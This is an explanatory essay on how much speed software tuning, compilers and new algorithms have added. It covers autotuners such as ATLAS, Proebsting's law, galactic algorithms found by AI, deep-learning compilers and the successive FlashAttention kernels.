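Across ten processors, ATLAS's search for the settings took between 8 minutes and more than 8 hours. Calculating them with the formulas took no measurable time once the hardware's properties were known. The table shows the speed of the block multiplication with the formulas' settings, as a percentage of its speed with the settings ATLAS found by searching.

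| Processor | Original formulas | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 117% | – |
| IBM Power 4 | 98% | – |
| IBM Power 3 | 97% | – |
| SGI R12K | 96% | – |
| Intel Pentium III | 94% | slightly over 100% |
| DEC Alpha 21264 | 93% | – |
| AMD Athlon MP | 80% | over 100% |
| AMD Opteron 240 | 62% | about 100% |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 60% | 97% |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 45% | about 100% |

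The formulas failed badly on the Itanium 2 because they sized blocks for the L1 cache, where that processor doesn't store floating-point numbers. On the Opteron, the search chose a 6 × 1 register tile, which should have needed more registers than the processor had, and a setting meant for processors with a combined multiply-add instruction, which the Opteron lacks. Yotov and colleagues found that this was fast because the setting stopped ATLAS from spacing out the multiplications and additions itself. The compiler could then use fewer registers, and the processor reordered the instructions as it ran them. They wrote that "search does not need to be intelligent to do the right thing". After they added a rule for such processors, the formulas nearly matched or beat the search on all four AMD and Pentium chips.

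So the search was useful for discovering a trick that the experts had missed. Once they understood it, a formula could reproduce it without a search. But Singh and Weaver object, in *Learning Models in Self-Optimizing Systems*, that building such formulas takes a deep understanding of both processor and algorithm, and can take years. Gunnels, Henry and van de Geijn (2001) had already suggested combining theory and search, using theory to narrow what an autotuner has to try.

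The limits that ATLAS's designers set on its search sometimes mattered more than the search method. On the UltraSPARC, ATLAS misidentified a 64 KB cache as 16 KB, so it never tried the larger blocks that the formulas gave. The best block width was 88 on the Alpha and around 360 on the Itanium 2, both above ATLAS's maximum of 80.

Some improvements were impossible with any combination of settings. The Pentium 4 has instructions that process two numbers at once, but ATLAS's generator couldn't produce code that used them. Its code ran at about 1.5 billion operations per second, while handwritten routines that used these instructions reached 3.3 billion, or 2.2 times the speed. On the same processor, the corrected formulas and the search differed by only 3%.

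Tuning each BLAS routine separately also rules out savings from merging routines. If a program calls several in a row, each may reread the same matrix from memory. *Reliable Generation of High-Performance* describes a compiler that searches for ways to merge such calls. Its developers had to create a new search space before the compiler could find these savings.

### Goto's handwritten routines

Kazushige Goto, then at the University of Texas, wrote the core of a matrix multiplication routine by hand in assembly language for each processor. Of the libraries that Yotov and colleagues tested on the Alpha, the full version of ATLAS was the fastest because it included Goto's code. Krivutsenko, in *GotoBLAS* (2008), called Goto's own library the fastest BLAS available.

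Goto's advantage came partly from using memory differently. ATLAS kept its main block in the L1 cache. Goto and van de Geijn, in *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*, observed that processors could usually read from the larger L2 cache fast enough to keep up with the arithmetic, so a larger block could be kept there. For a square block of width b, their analysis gives about 2b/3 arithmetic operations for each number moved to or from main memory. A block of width 64, which would fill a 32 KB L1 cache, allows about 43. A block of width 256 takes up 512 KB and allows about 171, so the same work moves only a quarter as much data to and from main memory.

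They also found that the processor's small table of recently used memory addresses, rather than the cache, often limited the block size. The processor stalls when an address is missing from this table, so Goto's routine copies each block into one continuous stretch of memory, which needs fewer entries.

Goto and van de Geijn still measured performance, but only near the few settings that their analysis suggested. For one Pentium 4, they also published a survey of 62,500 block sizes, with heights and widths from 8 to 2,000 in steps of 8. The fastest block took up about half of the L2 cache. Their usual rule would have made the block smaller because of the address table, but entries missing from that table slowed this processor less than others.

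ATLAS also used assembly code in their speed comparison, so the results can't show how much writing code by hand contributed on its own. The plan for using memory outlasted any of the code. Smith and van de Geijn wrote in *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2019) that Goto's algorithm had guided practical matrix multiplication on ordinary processors for almost two decades. The block dimensions changed with the hardware, from 32 × 56 on an early Alpha to 128 × 3,072 on an IBM PowerPC.

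An autotuner could have found those dimensions, but it could have moved the block to the L2 cache only if someone had made that an option.

### The plateau, and what a new chip does to it

The first round of tuning brought the largest gains. Hand-tuned code could run four times as fast as a compiler's code, and the gain over the simplest loops could be far larger. PHiPAC had already reached around 90% of peak in 1997, and the best result in ATLAS's later list was also 90%. The two lists cover different machines, so they don't prove that progress stopped, but code at 90% of a machine's peak can get only about 11% faster on that machine.

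For many settings, the choice of value within a good range also made almost no difference. On the Alpha, for example, unrolling the inner loop more than seven times had little further effect.

New hardware reopened the gap between tuned code and what the processor could do. When the Pentium 4 introduced new instructions, code that didn't use them ran far below the processor's peak speed. Processor makers have since added instructions that multiply small matrices directly. On one recent processor, the LX2, these can do four times as much arithmetic per second as the older instructions, so a routine that had reached the old limit would start at a quarter of the new one. The same cycle has occurred on GPUs with tuners for neural networks.

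A new compiler can have a similar effect. The first version of GCC for Sun's UltraSPARC could use only 16 of the processor's 32 floating-point registers, and ATLAS chose its settings accordingly. When a later version could use all 32, users could reinstall ATLAS and get a faster library within hours.

Most of the long-run gain came from the hardware. Hardware speed that doubles every eighteen months grows about 100-fold in ten years, whereas perfecting a routine that already runs at 90% of peak yields a one-time gain of at most 11%. Without retuning, though, users would have lost much of the benefit of each new processor.

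### Labour saved and speed gained

ATLAS did in hours tuning work that had taken experts months. Comparing it with the processor makers' libraries on speed alone understates that achievement, because ATLAS often only matched their speed.

Suppose that tuning a library by hand takes 1,000 hours of expert work per processor, or 10,000 hours for ten processors. If writing a generator takes no more than 1,000 hours, as Bilmes and colleagues' experience suggests, and each installation then runs unattended, the labour falls by at least a factor of ten. This would be true even if the generated libraries ran no faster than the handwritten ones.

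Some of the saved labour led to faster programs, because users got tuned routines for operations that processor makers had neglected and for machines that had no tuned library. But the generator mainly saved labour on work it already covered. Experts still had to write code for the Pentium 4's new instructions, and someone had to think of Goto's way of using the L2 cache.

The same distinction applies to an AI laboratory. Suppose engineers need three months to write kernels for a new chip, and an agent can write equally fast ones in a day. Training would cost the same with either set of kernels. But with the agent's, the laboratory could use the chip at full speed almost three months earlier, and the engineers could spend that time on something else.

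## Decades of progress in compilers and in algorithms

Compilers handle nearly all software, whereas self-tuning libraries covered a handful of routines. Researchers have worked to speed up compiled code since the 1950s. A compiler mostly keeps the programmer's method and looks for a faster way to carry it out, while algorithm designers look for a different method. Both fields have long enough records to calculate a yearly rate of improvement.

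### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year. He suggested that programming-language researchers should perhaps work on programmers' productivity instead. *Yannis's Law* describes his proposal as meant to provoke rather than predict.

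*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains where the law's 18-year doubling time came from. The calculation uses the ratio between the running times of benchmark programs compiled without optimizations and with them. Proebsting assumed a ratio of 4 and 36 years of research, and had picked both numbers to get two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years.

Scott then ran the test on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor, using a standard set of programs called SPEC95. For the optimized speeds, Scott used the manufacturer's best published results, since a manufacturer has a strong incentive to find good compiler settings. On average, optimization sped up eight programs that work mainly with integers by a factor of 3.3, and nine numerical programs by a factor of 8.1. Two numerical programs that became about 17 times as fast raise the second average. The median numerical program became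 5.9 times as fast. Over 45 years of research, that is a doubling every 17.6 years, almost exactly Proebsting's figure.

The test has biases in both directions. Scott's C compiler still did some optimization when it was supposedly off, so the integer result is probably too low. For the numerical programs, Scott compiled the unoptimized versions with GNU's Fortran compiler, while the optimized results presumably came from the manufacturer's own, so part of the 8.1 may come from the difference between the two compilers. Counting from zero in 1955 also overstates what later research added, because IBM's first Fortran compiler, released in 1957, already optimized its code. As a post on the blog Computational Complexity notes, some compiler optimizations eventually move into the hardware, so switching off the compiler's version no longer shows their value.

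A more direct test is to compile the same program with an old compiler and a new one. *On Proebsting's Law* (zeux, 2022) does this with LLVM 2.7, from 2010, and LLVM 11, from 2020, on a library that processes 3D models. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of about 1.5× over that period. On twelve of the library's algorithms, the results ranged from 5% slower to 26% less running time, and the average speedup was 1.13×. The new compiler also took about twice as long to compile optimized code. zeux proposed changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, and added that the interval keeps growing.

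| Test | Speedup | Period | Implied time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 4× | 36 years | 18 years |
| Scott, integer programs | 3.3× | 45 years | 26 years |
| Scott, numerical programs | 8.1× | 45 years | 15 years |
| zeux, twelve algorithms | 1.13× | about 10 years | about 60 years |

The last row probably understates what compilers achieved, because zeux had already tuned this library carefully by hand. Readers made this objection to an earlier version of the essay, zeux's *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?* (2021). One of them, Anton Ertl, had compared GCC versions from 1997 and 2015 on several variants of one program. The newer compiler sped up the least tuned variants quite a bit and the carefully tuned ones very little. But Ertl added that programmers usually tune code when its speed matters. This seems true of an AI laboratory's main training code, so the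 low figure may be more relevant there.

Slow progress can still be worthwhile. Scott quotes the computer scientist Bill Pugh's reply to Proebsting that nobody would give up an available 3.3× speedup. Compiler research also costs little compared with all the computers that run compiled programs.

### Searching for settings and learning decisions

A compiler applies dozens of optimizations, and their order matters because one can create or destroy an opportunity for another. Compiler developers usually fix one order that works reasonably well for most programs. Almagor, Cooper and colleagues (2004), in *Finding Effective Compilation Sequences*, searched for a separate order for each program. They needed 200 to 4,550 compilations to find orders that were 15–25% better than the fixed one. Under Proebsting's law, compilers would take four to six years to improve that much.

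However, their baseline was their own research compiler's fixed order, which developers had probably tuned less than GCC's. They also tested every possible order in five smaller cases. About 80% of the local optima, meaning orders that no single change would improve, were within 5–10% of the best one. So a simple search will usually find an order close to the best, which leaves little room for a cleverer search to improve on it.

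One compiler setting can speed up a program more than years of compiler development. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026) reports timings for a program that solves Einstein's equations of gravity. The program took 103.4 seconds when compiled with GCC 14 at its highest standard optimization level. Adding an option that lets the compiler use every instruction the machine's processor offers cut this to 83.9 seconds, a 23% speedup. Without the option, LLVM 22 produced a program 9% faster than GCC's, but when both compilers used the option, GCC's program was faster. Software companies often leave such options off because their programs also have to run on older processors.

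Searching for each program's best settings means compiling and testing it many times. Google's MLGO avoids this by training a neural network in advance and building it into LLVM, where it makes particular decisions during ordinary compilation. *MLGO* (Trofin, Qian and colleagues, 2021) started with inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining saves the work of making the call and can reveal further optimizations, but it can also make the program larger. LLVM's developers had written rules by hand to decide when to inline. With the network deciding instead, programs came out 3–7% smaller than with LLVM's strongest setting for reducing size.

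Google later used the same approach to choose which values to keep in a processor's registers. This let several of its large data-centre programs handle 0.3–1.5% more requests per second. A 1% gain is valuable at that scale, but it equals only about three months' progress at Proebsting's rate.

### From Python to tuned machine code

Compilers improve slowly, yet programmers sometimes report speedups of many thousands of times. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), for example, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an 18-core Intel machine, starting with three nested loops in Python.

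| Version | Seconds | Speedup over previous version | Share of the machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | under 0.01% |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8× | 0.01% |
| C | 543 | 4.4× | 0.03% |
| Parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8× | 0.24% |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4× | 4.3% |
| Plus vectorization | 1.10 | 3.5× | 15% |
| Plus hand-picked instructions | 0.41 | 2.7× | 40% |

The last version is more than 60,000 times as fast as the first, yet both do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications.

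The first two steps, from Python to Java and then to C, make the program 47 times faster. Python's interpreter has to check what kind of numbers it is handling at every operation, whereas a C compiler determines this once, before the program runs. Most of this gain therefore comes from compilers, but a person first has to rewrite the program in a language that makes it possible.

Next, the programmers divided the loops among the 18 cores. Each row of the result is independent of the others, so a compiler could have done this safely. GCC has an option for it, though it is off by default.

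The largest of the later gains, 18.4×, came from repeatedly dividing the matrices into quarters until the pieces fit in the processor's caches. Some research compilers can cut simple loops like these into blocks automatically, but standard compilers usually leave the loops in the order the programmer wrote, which can be slow. In a similar exercise for Leiserson's performance-engineering course at MIT, swapping two of the three loops made the C program 6.5 times as fast.

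Vectorization means using instructions that process several numbers at once. With the right settings, the compiler did this by itself, for a gain of 3.5×. The programmers got another 2.7× by choosing the instructions by hand, because the compiler hadn't used them as well as it could have. Similarly, zeux found that LLVM 11 failed to vectorize any of four short numerical routines that seem ideal for vectorization.

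So an unusually capable compiler could have found the parallel loops, the blocks and the vectorization, which together make the program about 500× faster than plain C. But these loops are about as easy to analyze as loops get. In ordinary programs, a compiler often can't prove that two operations never touch the same memory, so it can't reorder them.

The 60,000× speedup also depends on using plain Python as the baseline. In the course version of the exercise, the final program took 0.39 seconds and Intel's matrix library took 0.41, so the program was only about 5% faster than the library.

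### What a new algorithm can do that tuning can't

The last program runs at 40% of the machine's peak speed, so tuning alone could make it at most about 2.5 times as fast. It would then take 0.17 seconds, the time the machine needs for 137 billion operations at peak speed.

In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, though it needs more additions. His method also works when the four entries of each matrix are themselves matrices. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a program can therefore cut each into four 2,048 × 2,048 blocks, do seven block multiplications instead of eight, and use the same method for each of those.

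After five rounds, the blocks are 128 × 128 and the number of multiplications has fallen to (7/8)⁵, or 51%, of the original. With the extra additions, the total is about 72 billion operations. At peak speed, the same machine would finish in 0.09 seconds, about half of what had seemed to be the minimum time.

A real program gains less, because the extra additions are limited by memory bandwidth (they move a lot of data for very little arithmetic) and small blocks run less efficiently than large ones. The rounding errors also change, which is one reason a compiler couldn't make this change by itself. But the advantage grows with the size of the matrices, because each doubling of the width allows another round, which removes an eighth of the remaining multiplications. Tuning, by contrast, usually speeds up a program by about the same factor however large the problem is.

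AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, later found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with one fewer multiplication than two rounds of Strassen's method require.

### How fast algorithms have improved

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected the history of 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family is the set of algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. For each family, they estimated how many operations the best known algorithm needed at different times and compared the average yearly improvement with that of hardware since the late 1970s.

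Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. For some problems, the early algorithms were already the best possible. For example, sorting n numbers by comparing pairs requires at least about n log n comparisons, and merge sort achieved that in the 1940s. Other problems may have received little attention or remained too hard. At the other extreme, 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found an algorithm whose running time grew only as a power of n to replace one whose running time grew exponentially.

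The results for the families in between depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The fast Fourier transform reduces the operations needed from n² to n log n, which cuts the work about 100-fold for a thousand points, 50,000-fold for a million and 33-million-fold for a billion. The same invention therefore looks like slow or rapid progress depending on how much data the user has.

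For problems of size one thousand, the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year, close to the roughly 5% that Scott's average implies for numerical programs. The advantage of algorithms over compilers comes from large problems and from the minority of families with a breakthrough. A family may go decades without progress and then improve a thousandfold in one paper, so the average yearly rate poorly predicts progress in any particular year.

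The comparison probably favours algorithms somewhat. Sherry and Thompson worked mainly from formulas that describe how the number of operations grows but leave out constant factors. Reducing the number of operations also doesn't always save time, as FFTW's developers found. For algorithms that train language models, researchers estimate how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same performance. This avoids both problems but introduces others.

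### Why many better algorithms never pay

Computer scientists write O(n²) or O(n log n) to mean that running time grows no faster than n² or n log n, up to a constant factor, once n is large enough. The notation is useful because the bound holds on any machine, but it doesn't specify the constant or how large n must be.

Matrix multiplication is a good example. For two n × n matrices, the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations and Strassen's about n^2.81. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent to 2.25. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November the AI proved that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Algorithms for this problem therefore have a limit of their own, but it applies to how the number of operations grows with n, not to speed at any particular size.

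For matrices of width 4,096, n³ is 512 times as large as n^2.25. But if the n^2.25 algorithm has a constant factor of one million and the n³ algorithm has a constant factor of one, the first is slower until n^0.75 reaches a million, at a width of 100 million. A matrix of that width contains 10^16 numbers and takes up 80 million gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, discusses "galactic algorithms", the common name for methods that would be worth using only on inputs larger than anyone will ever encounter. Recht traces the problem to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 proposed judging algorithms by how their running time grows with input size. Edmonds already worried that applying this rule rigidly would hold back practical work. For instance, an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as efficient under the definition that later became standard.

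Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, finds that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms appear to be galactic. The first of the new algorithms for multiplying two n-digit numbers reduced the power of the logarithm in O(n log n) from 1 to 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks these records. If the old and new algorithms had equal constant factors, the new one would save less than one operation in 10⁵⁴ on numbers with a billion binary digits.

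The fast Fourier transform, which takes roughly N log N operations, is also not optimal. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI's AI proved the minimum is roughly N times the square root of log N, in a standard model that counts only weighted sums of two values. For a million points, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even if the new method had the same constant as the old one, it would be only about 4.5 times as fast. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that the first improvement, in October, beats the old algorithm "in some VERY theoretical sense".

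### Is the new 3-SAT algorithm practical?

The most striking of these results concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition has at most three parts, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n combinations of values, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

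Researchers have found faster methods for 3-SAT, but all of them still take exponential time. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* lists the August 2026 record as about 1.307^n steps for n variables. For 100 variables, this is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with 10^30 for checking every combination of values. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, every 3-SAT algorithm must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so better algorithms could lower the exponent but not below cn.

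In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the input's size, as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. An internal Claude model at Anthropic independently found an algorithm that also beats every exponential bound. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model discovered the algorithm's core with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

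But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2. For 65,536 variables, log n is 16, so log log n and √log n are both 4. The fraction is then 1, and the formula gives 2^n, the same as trying every choice. To beat the old record of 1.307^n, the fraction has to fall below 0.386, which happens only when n exceeds about 2^558, or 10^168. For comparison, Recht puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^80.

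The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the formula above needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), and the version in the paper's main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. On any input that fits in a computer, OpenAI's algorithm therefore tries every choice and is much slower than the earlier record holder.

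People who need to solve such problems will keep using existing programs, which superoptimizers also use to check their results. According to MIT lecture notes, these programs often work very efficiently in practice, although they still fail on some real inputs. The new method also doesn't help solve other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, any faster. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, as Computational Complexity explains.

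The result does change what researchers should expect to be possible. They had used the hypothesis to argue that much faster algorithms don't exist for many other problems. Those arguments no longer work, though their conclusions may still be true. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and simplification sometimes leads to practical methods. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, could be solved in polynomial time, but his algorithm was too slow for everyday use. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar published a different polynomial-time algorithm, and methods developed from it are now standard.

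Nothing comparable has happened for 3-SAT so far, and it would probably take a different kind of search. The growth rate of an algorithm's running time is an objective that suits current AI well, because a proof checker can verify it. But an AI can score perfectly on that objective with an impractical program. To find a faster solver, the AI would have to be scored on running time for inputs that people actually have.

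## Tuning deep-learning programs, and the hardware limit on attention

Developers of deep-learning software score programs on inputs that people use. A neural network applies the same few operations to arrays of known sizes, so an optimizer can time each candidate program on the exact sizes and chip that the network will use.

### From a neural network to kernels

A deep-learning compiler first represents the network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge is a tensor, an array of numbers that one operation passes to the next. The compiler then divides the graph into small groups of operations and looks for a fast program, called a kernel, for each group. Finally, a code generator turns these kernels into instructions for a particular chip, as *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) describes.

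Some of the choices are the ones ATLAS searched, such as tile sizes, loop order and unrolling. The compiler can also fuse operations, or do several in one kernel. Suppose a network adds a constant to every number in a 1 GB tensor and then sets the negative results to zero. Two separate kernels each read and write the tensor once, moving 4 GB in total. A fused kernel moves 2 GB, so the minimum time on an H100 falls from 1.2 to 0.6 milliseconds. The compiler also chooses the order in which memory holds a tensor's numbers, since an order that suits one kernel may slow down the next. It can also rewrite the graph. For instance, if a network multiplies the same matrix X by both A and B, the compiler can put A and B side by side and do one larger multiplication.

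### AutoTVM and Ansor: predicting which programs are fast

AutoTVM, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, tunes one operation at a time. Its search space can contain billions of programs for a single GPU operation, far too many to time at a few seconds each. AutoTVM therefore trains a model to predict which programs are fast:

1. The user writes the operation as a formula, which leaves open how to compute it.
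2. AutoTVM searches for promising programs using the model's predictions, which are much quicker than real timings.
3. It times a small batch on the chip. Most of the batch comes from the model's favourites, but a few programs (5%, for example) are random, in case the model is wrong.
4. It retrains the model on the new timings and repeats the process.

The model only has to rank programs by speed, and training it to do this worked slightly better than training it to predict exact running times.

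A thousand trials at three seconds each take 50 minutes. On the image-recognition operations that Chen and colleagues tested, the learned model led to programs twice as fast as those from random search. Reusing timings from earlier operations made the search 2 to 10 times faster.

Complete networks tuned with AutoTVM ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as in existing frameworks. Chen and colleagues describe AutoTVM only as competitive with the best hand-tuned libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN. Like ATLAS, it was most useful where experts hadn't already tuned the code by hand, including on chips that cuDNN doesn't support and for fused operations that no library contained.

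*Ansor* (2020) enlarged the search space and found fast programs that earlier systems could not have generated. It also spent more of its trials on the parts of a network that limited overall speed, a sensible choice given Amdahl's law. Its best result was 3.8 times as fast as the existing libraries and search systems. *Toward Compiler World Models* reports matching the quality of Ansor's search with a tenth of the measurements, as well as significant improvements in end-to-end performance.

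### TASO and Mirage: superoptimizers for tensors

AutoTVM takes the operations in the graph as given. TASO, which Zhihao Jia and colleagues presented in 2019, is a superoptimizer for the graph itself. According to *Optimizing Tensor Computation Graphs with Equality Saturation and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), it generates every replacement rule up to a certain size and checks each against human-written descriptions of the operations. It then searches for a good series of replacements while also choosing memory layouts. A survey, *Enabling Resource-efficient AIoT System with Cross-level Optimization* (2023), gives TASO's speedup over existing frameworks as 2.8×, presumably in the best case.

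TASO applies its replacements one after another, so, like STOKE, it may need to take a step that makes the program slower to reach a later improvement. It accepts some of these steps, up to a fixed limit. *Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization* (2021) avoids the problem by storing many equivalent graphs in one compact structure and choosing the best at the end.

*Mirage* (2024) searches below the level of the graph as well. A GPU runs a kernel as many blocks of threads, and Mirage chooses what to compute at all three levels together. To keep the search manageable, it discards whole groups of programs based on simplified descriptions of them. Its programs ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as those from other optimizers, even for networks that people had already optimized heavily.

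Most of these figures are ranges or best cases across many networks and chips, so they don't show how close the programs came to the hardware limit. The record for attention is better, because experts have optimized the same computation on three generations of NVIDIA chips and reported the share of the chip's peak speed they reached each time.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from other tokens. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, and an operation called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The model then uses the weights to average a set of vectors called values. Most of the arithmetic is in two matrix multiplications, one to compute the scores and one to average the values.

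A text of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores, which take up 134 MB at two bytes each. An A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip before the H100, has only about 20 MB of the fast memory that its kernels use for working data. The standard program therefore wrote the scores to main memory, read them back for softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) eliminated this traffic by computing attention one block at a time. Softmax needs the sum over all the scores and, for numerical safety, the largest score, so FlashAttention keeps running versions of both. Suppose the first block contains the scores 2 and 1. With the largest score subtracted from each, their exponentials add up to 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.37. If the next block contains a single score, 4, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻², which gives 0.19, and adds 1 for the new score. The result, 1.19,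 is the same as if it had processed all three scores at once. The kernel corrects the running average in the same way, so only the final output has to go to main memory.

In training, the standard program also saves the attention weights for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recomputes them instead. On an A100, it did 13% more arithmetic but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time for attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a 5.7× speedup. The A100's memory can move about 1.5 trillion bytes per second, so moving 40.3 GB takes at least 27 milliseconds, and tuning could not have made the standard program as fast as FlashAttention.

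A search over whole operations, like TASO's, could not have found this improvement either, because it required splitting softmax into pieces. Milakov and Gimelshein had already published the mathematical trick for doing so in 2018. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can have fundamentally less memory traffic across all sizes of fast memory, so later improvements had to come from elsewhere.

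The speedup for whole training runs depended on the baseline and on the length of the text. FlashAttention trained GPT-2 on texts of about a thousand tokens three times as fast as two widely used implementations did. It trained BERT, another language model, on texts half as long, and was only 15% faster than the record in an industry speed contest.

### FlashAttention-2: dividing up the work

According to Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023), FlashAttention still reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak speed, or up to 124 trillion operations per second. Large matrix multiplications reach 80–90% of peak.

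In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) found that the original FlashAttention split its work badly. The A100 has 108 processors, and FlashAttention gave each one a separate attention head, one of the independent copies of attention in a layer. With a single long text and 16 heads, 92 processors were idle. FlashAttention-2 also splits the text among processors, an idea Dao credits to Phil Tillet. Within each processor, it assigns the work so that groups of threads no longer have to exchange partial results. It also postpones divisions until the end, because an ordinary arithmetic operation on the A100 takes 16 times as long as one in a matrix multiplication.

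These changes roughly doubled the speed, to as much as 73% of peak. Tuning settings was a small part of the work. Dao chose block sizes by hand from essentially four options.

### FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4: adapting to new chips

The same code reached 335 trillion operations per second on an H100, faster than on the A100 but only about a third of the new chip's peak. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised the speed to 740 trillion, or 75% of peak.

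Softmax's exponentials were a large part of the problem. For a block of 128 × 128 scores, the H100's matrix units need 2,048 clock cycles, and a separate unit needs 1,024 cycles for the exponentials. If the kernel does these one after the other, the matrix units are busy only two thirds of the time. The H100's matrix units can run in the background, so FlashAttention-3 has two groups of threads take turns, with one computing exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. It also overlaps the two kinds of work within each group. In one test, the full version ran at 661 trillion operations per second, compared with 570 trillion for a version with only some of these changes.

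NVIDIA's next chip, the B200, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials. Each now takes 1,024 cycles per block, so unless the two overlap, the matrix units would be idle half the time. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 because the chip lacks the matrix instructions it uses. A version of attention written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, was 2.1 to 2.7 times slower than the eventual FlashAttention-4, so it reached no more than about a third of the chip's peak speed.

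Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) reached 71% with *FlashAttention-4*. They redesigned the overlap and moved 10–25% of the exponentials to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, using a polynomial that gives almost the same answer after rounding to 16 bits. The kernel also skips the correction to the running sum unless the largest score has risen enough to matter. It was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, but newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and run at similar speeds.

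The improvements since then have been smaller. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent at NVIDIA worked on the kernel for seven days and beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% and a recent version of cuDNN by up to 3.5%. Google's AlphaEvolve has also sped up an attention kernel.

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes the fastest B200 kernel so far. When every token can use every other token, the kernel subtracts a fixed number from all scores instead of the running maximum, which removes the need for corrections. It also replaces every exponential with an approximation that is faster to compute. The forward pass, which computes the model's output, is 13% faster than with FlashAttention-4.

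But language models that write text use causal attention, in which each token can use only earlier ones. With causal attention, the gain was only 3.1% for both passes together, and the forward pass was slightly slower. The new kernel is also less accurate. In the worst case, the error in one of the quantities used for training was about six times as large as FlashAttention-4's. An evaluator that allowed less error would reject some of the speedup.

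### How much headroom is left

The table gives the best speed reported for each kernel. The last column gives the headroom, which is the chip's advertised peak speed divided by the kernel's speed. A kernel running at 75% of peak has a headroom of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33×.

| Kernel | Chip | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 124 | 40% | 2.50× |
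| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% | 1.37× |
| FlashAttention-2, same code | H100 | 335 | 34% | 2.94× |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% | 1.33× |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | 1.41× |
| NVIDIA's agent (2026) | B200 | 1,668 | 74% | 1.35× |
| Stashuk and colleagues (2026) | B200 | 1,787 | 79% | 1.27× |

Between the first row and the last, attention became 14 times as fast, because the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold and the share of that peak the code reached doubled. The doubling understates the value of the software work, since old code lost much of its efficiency on each new chip or stopped running. Still, most of that work went into adapting code to new chips.

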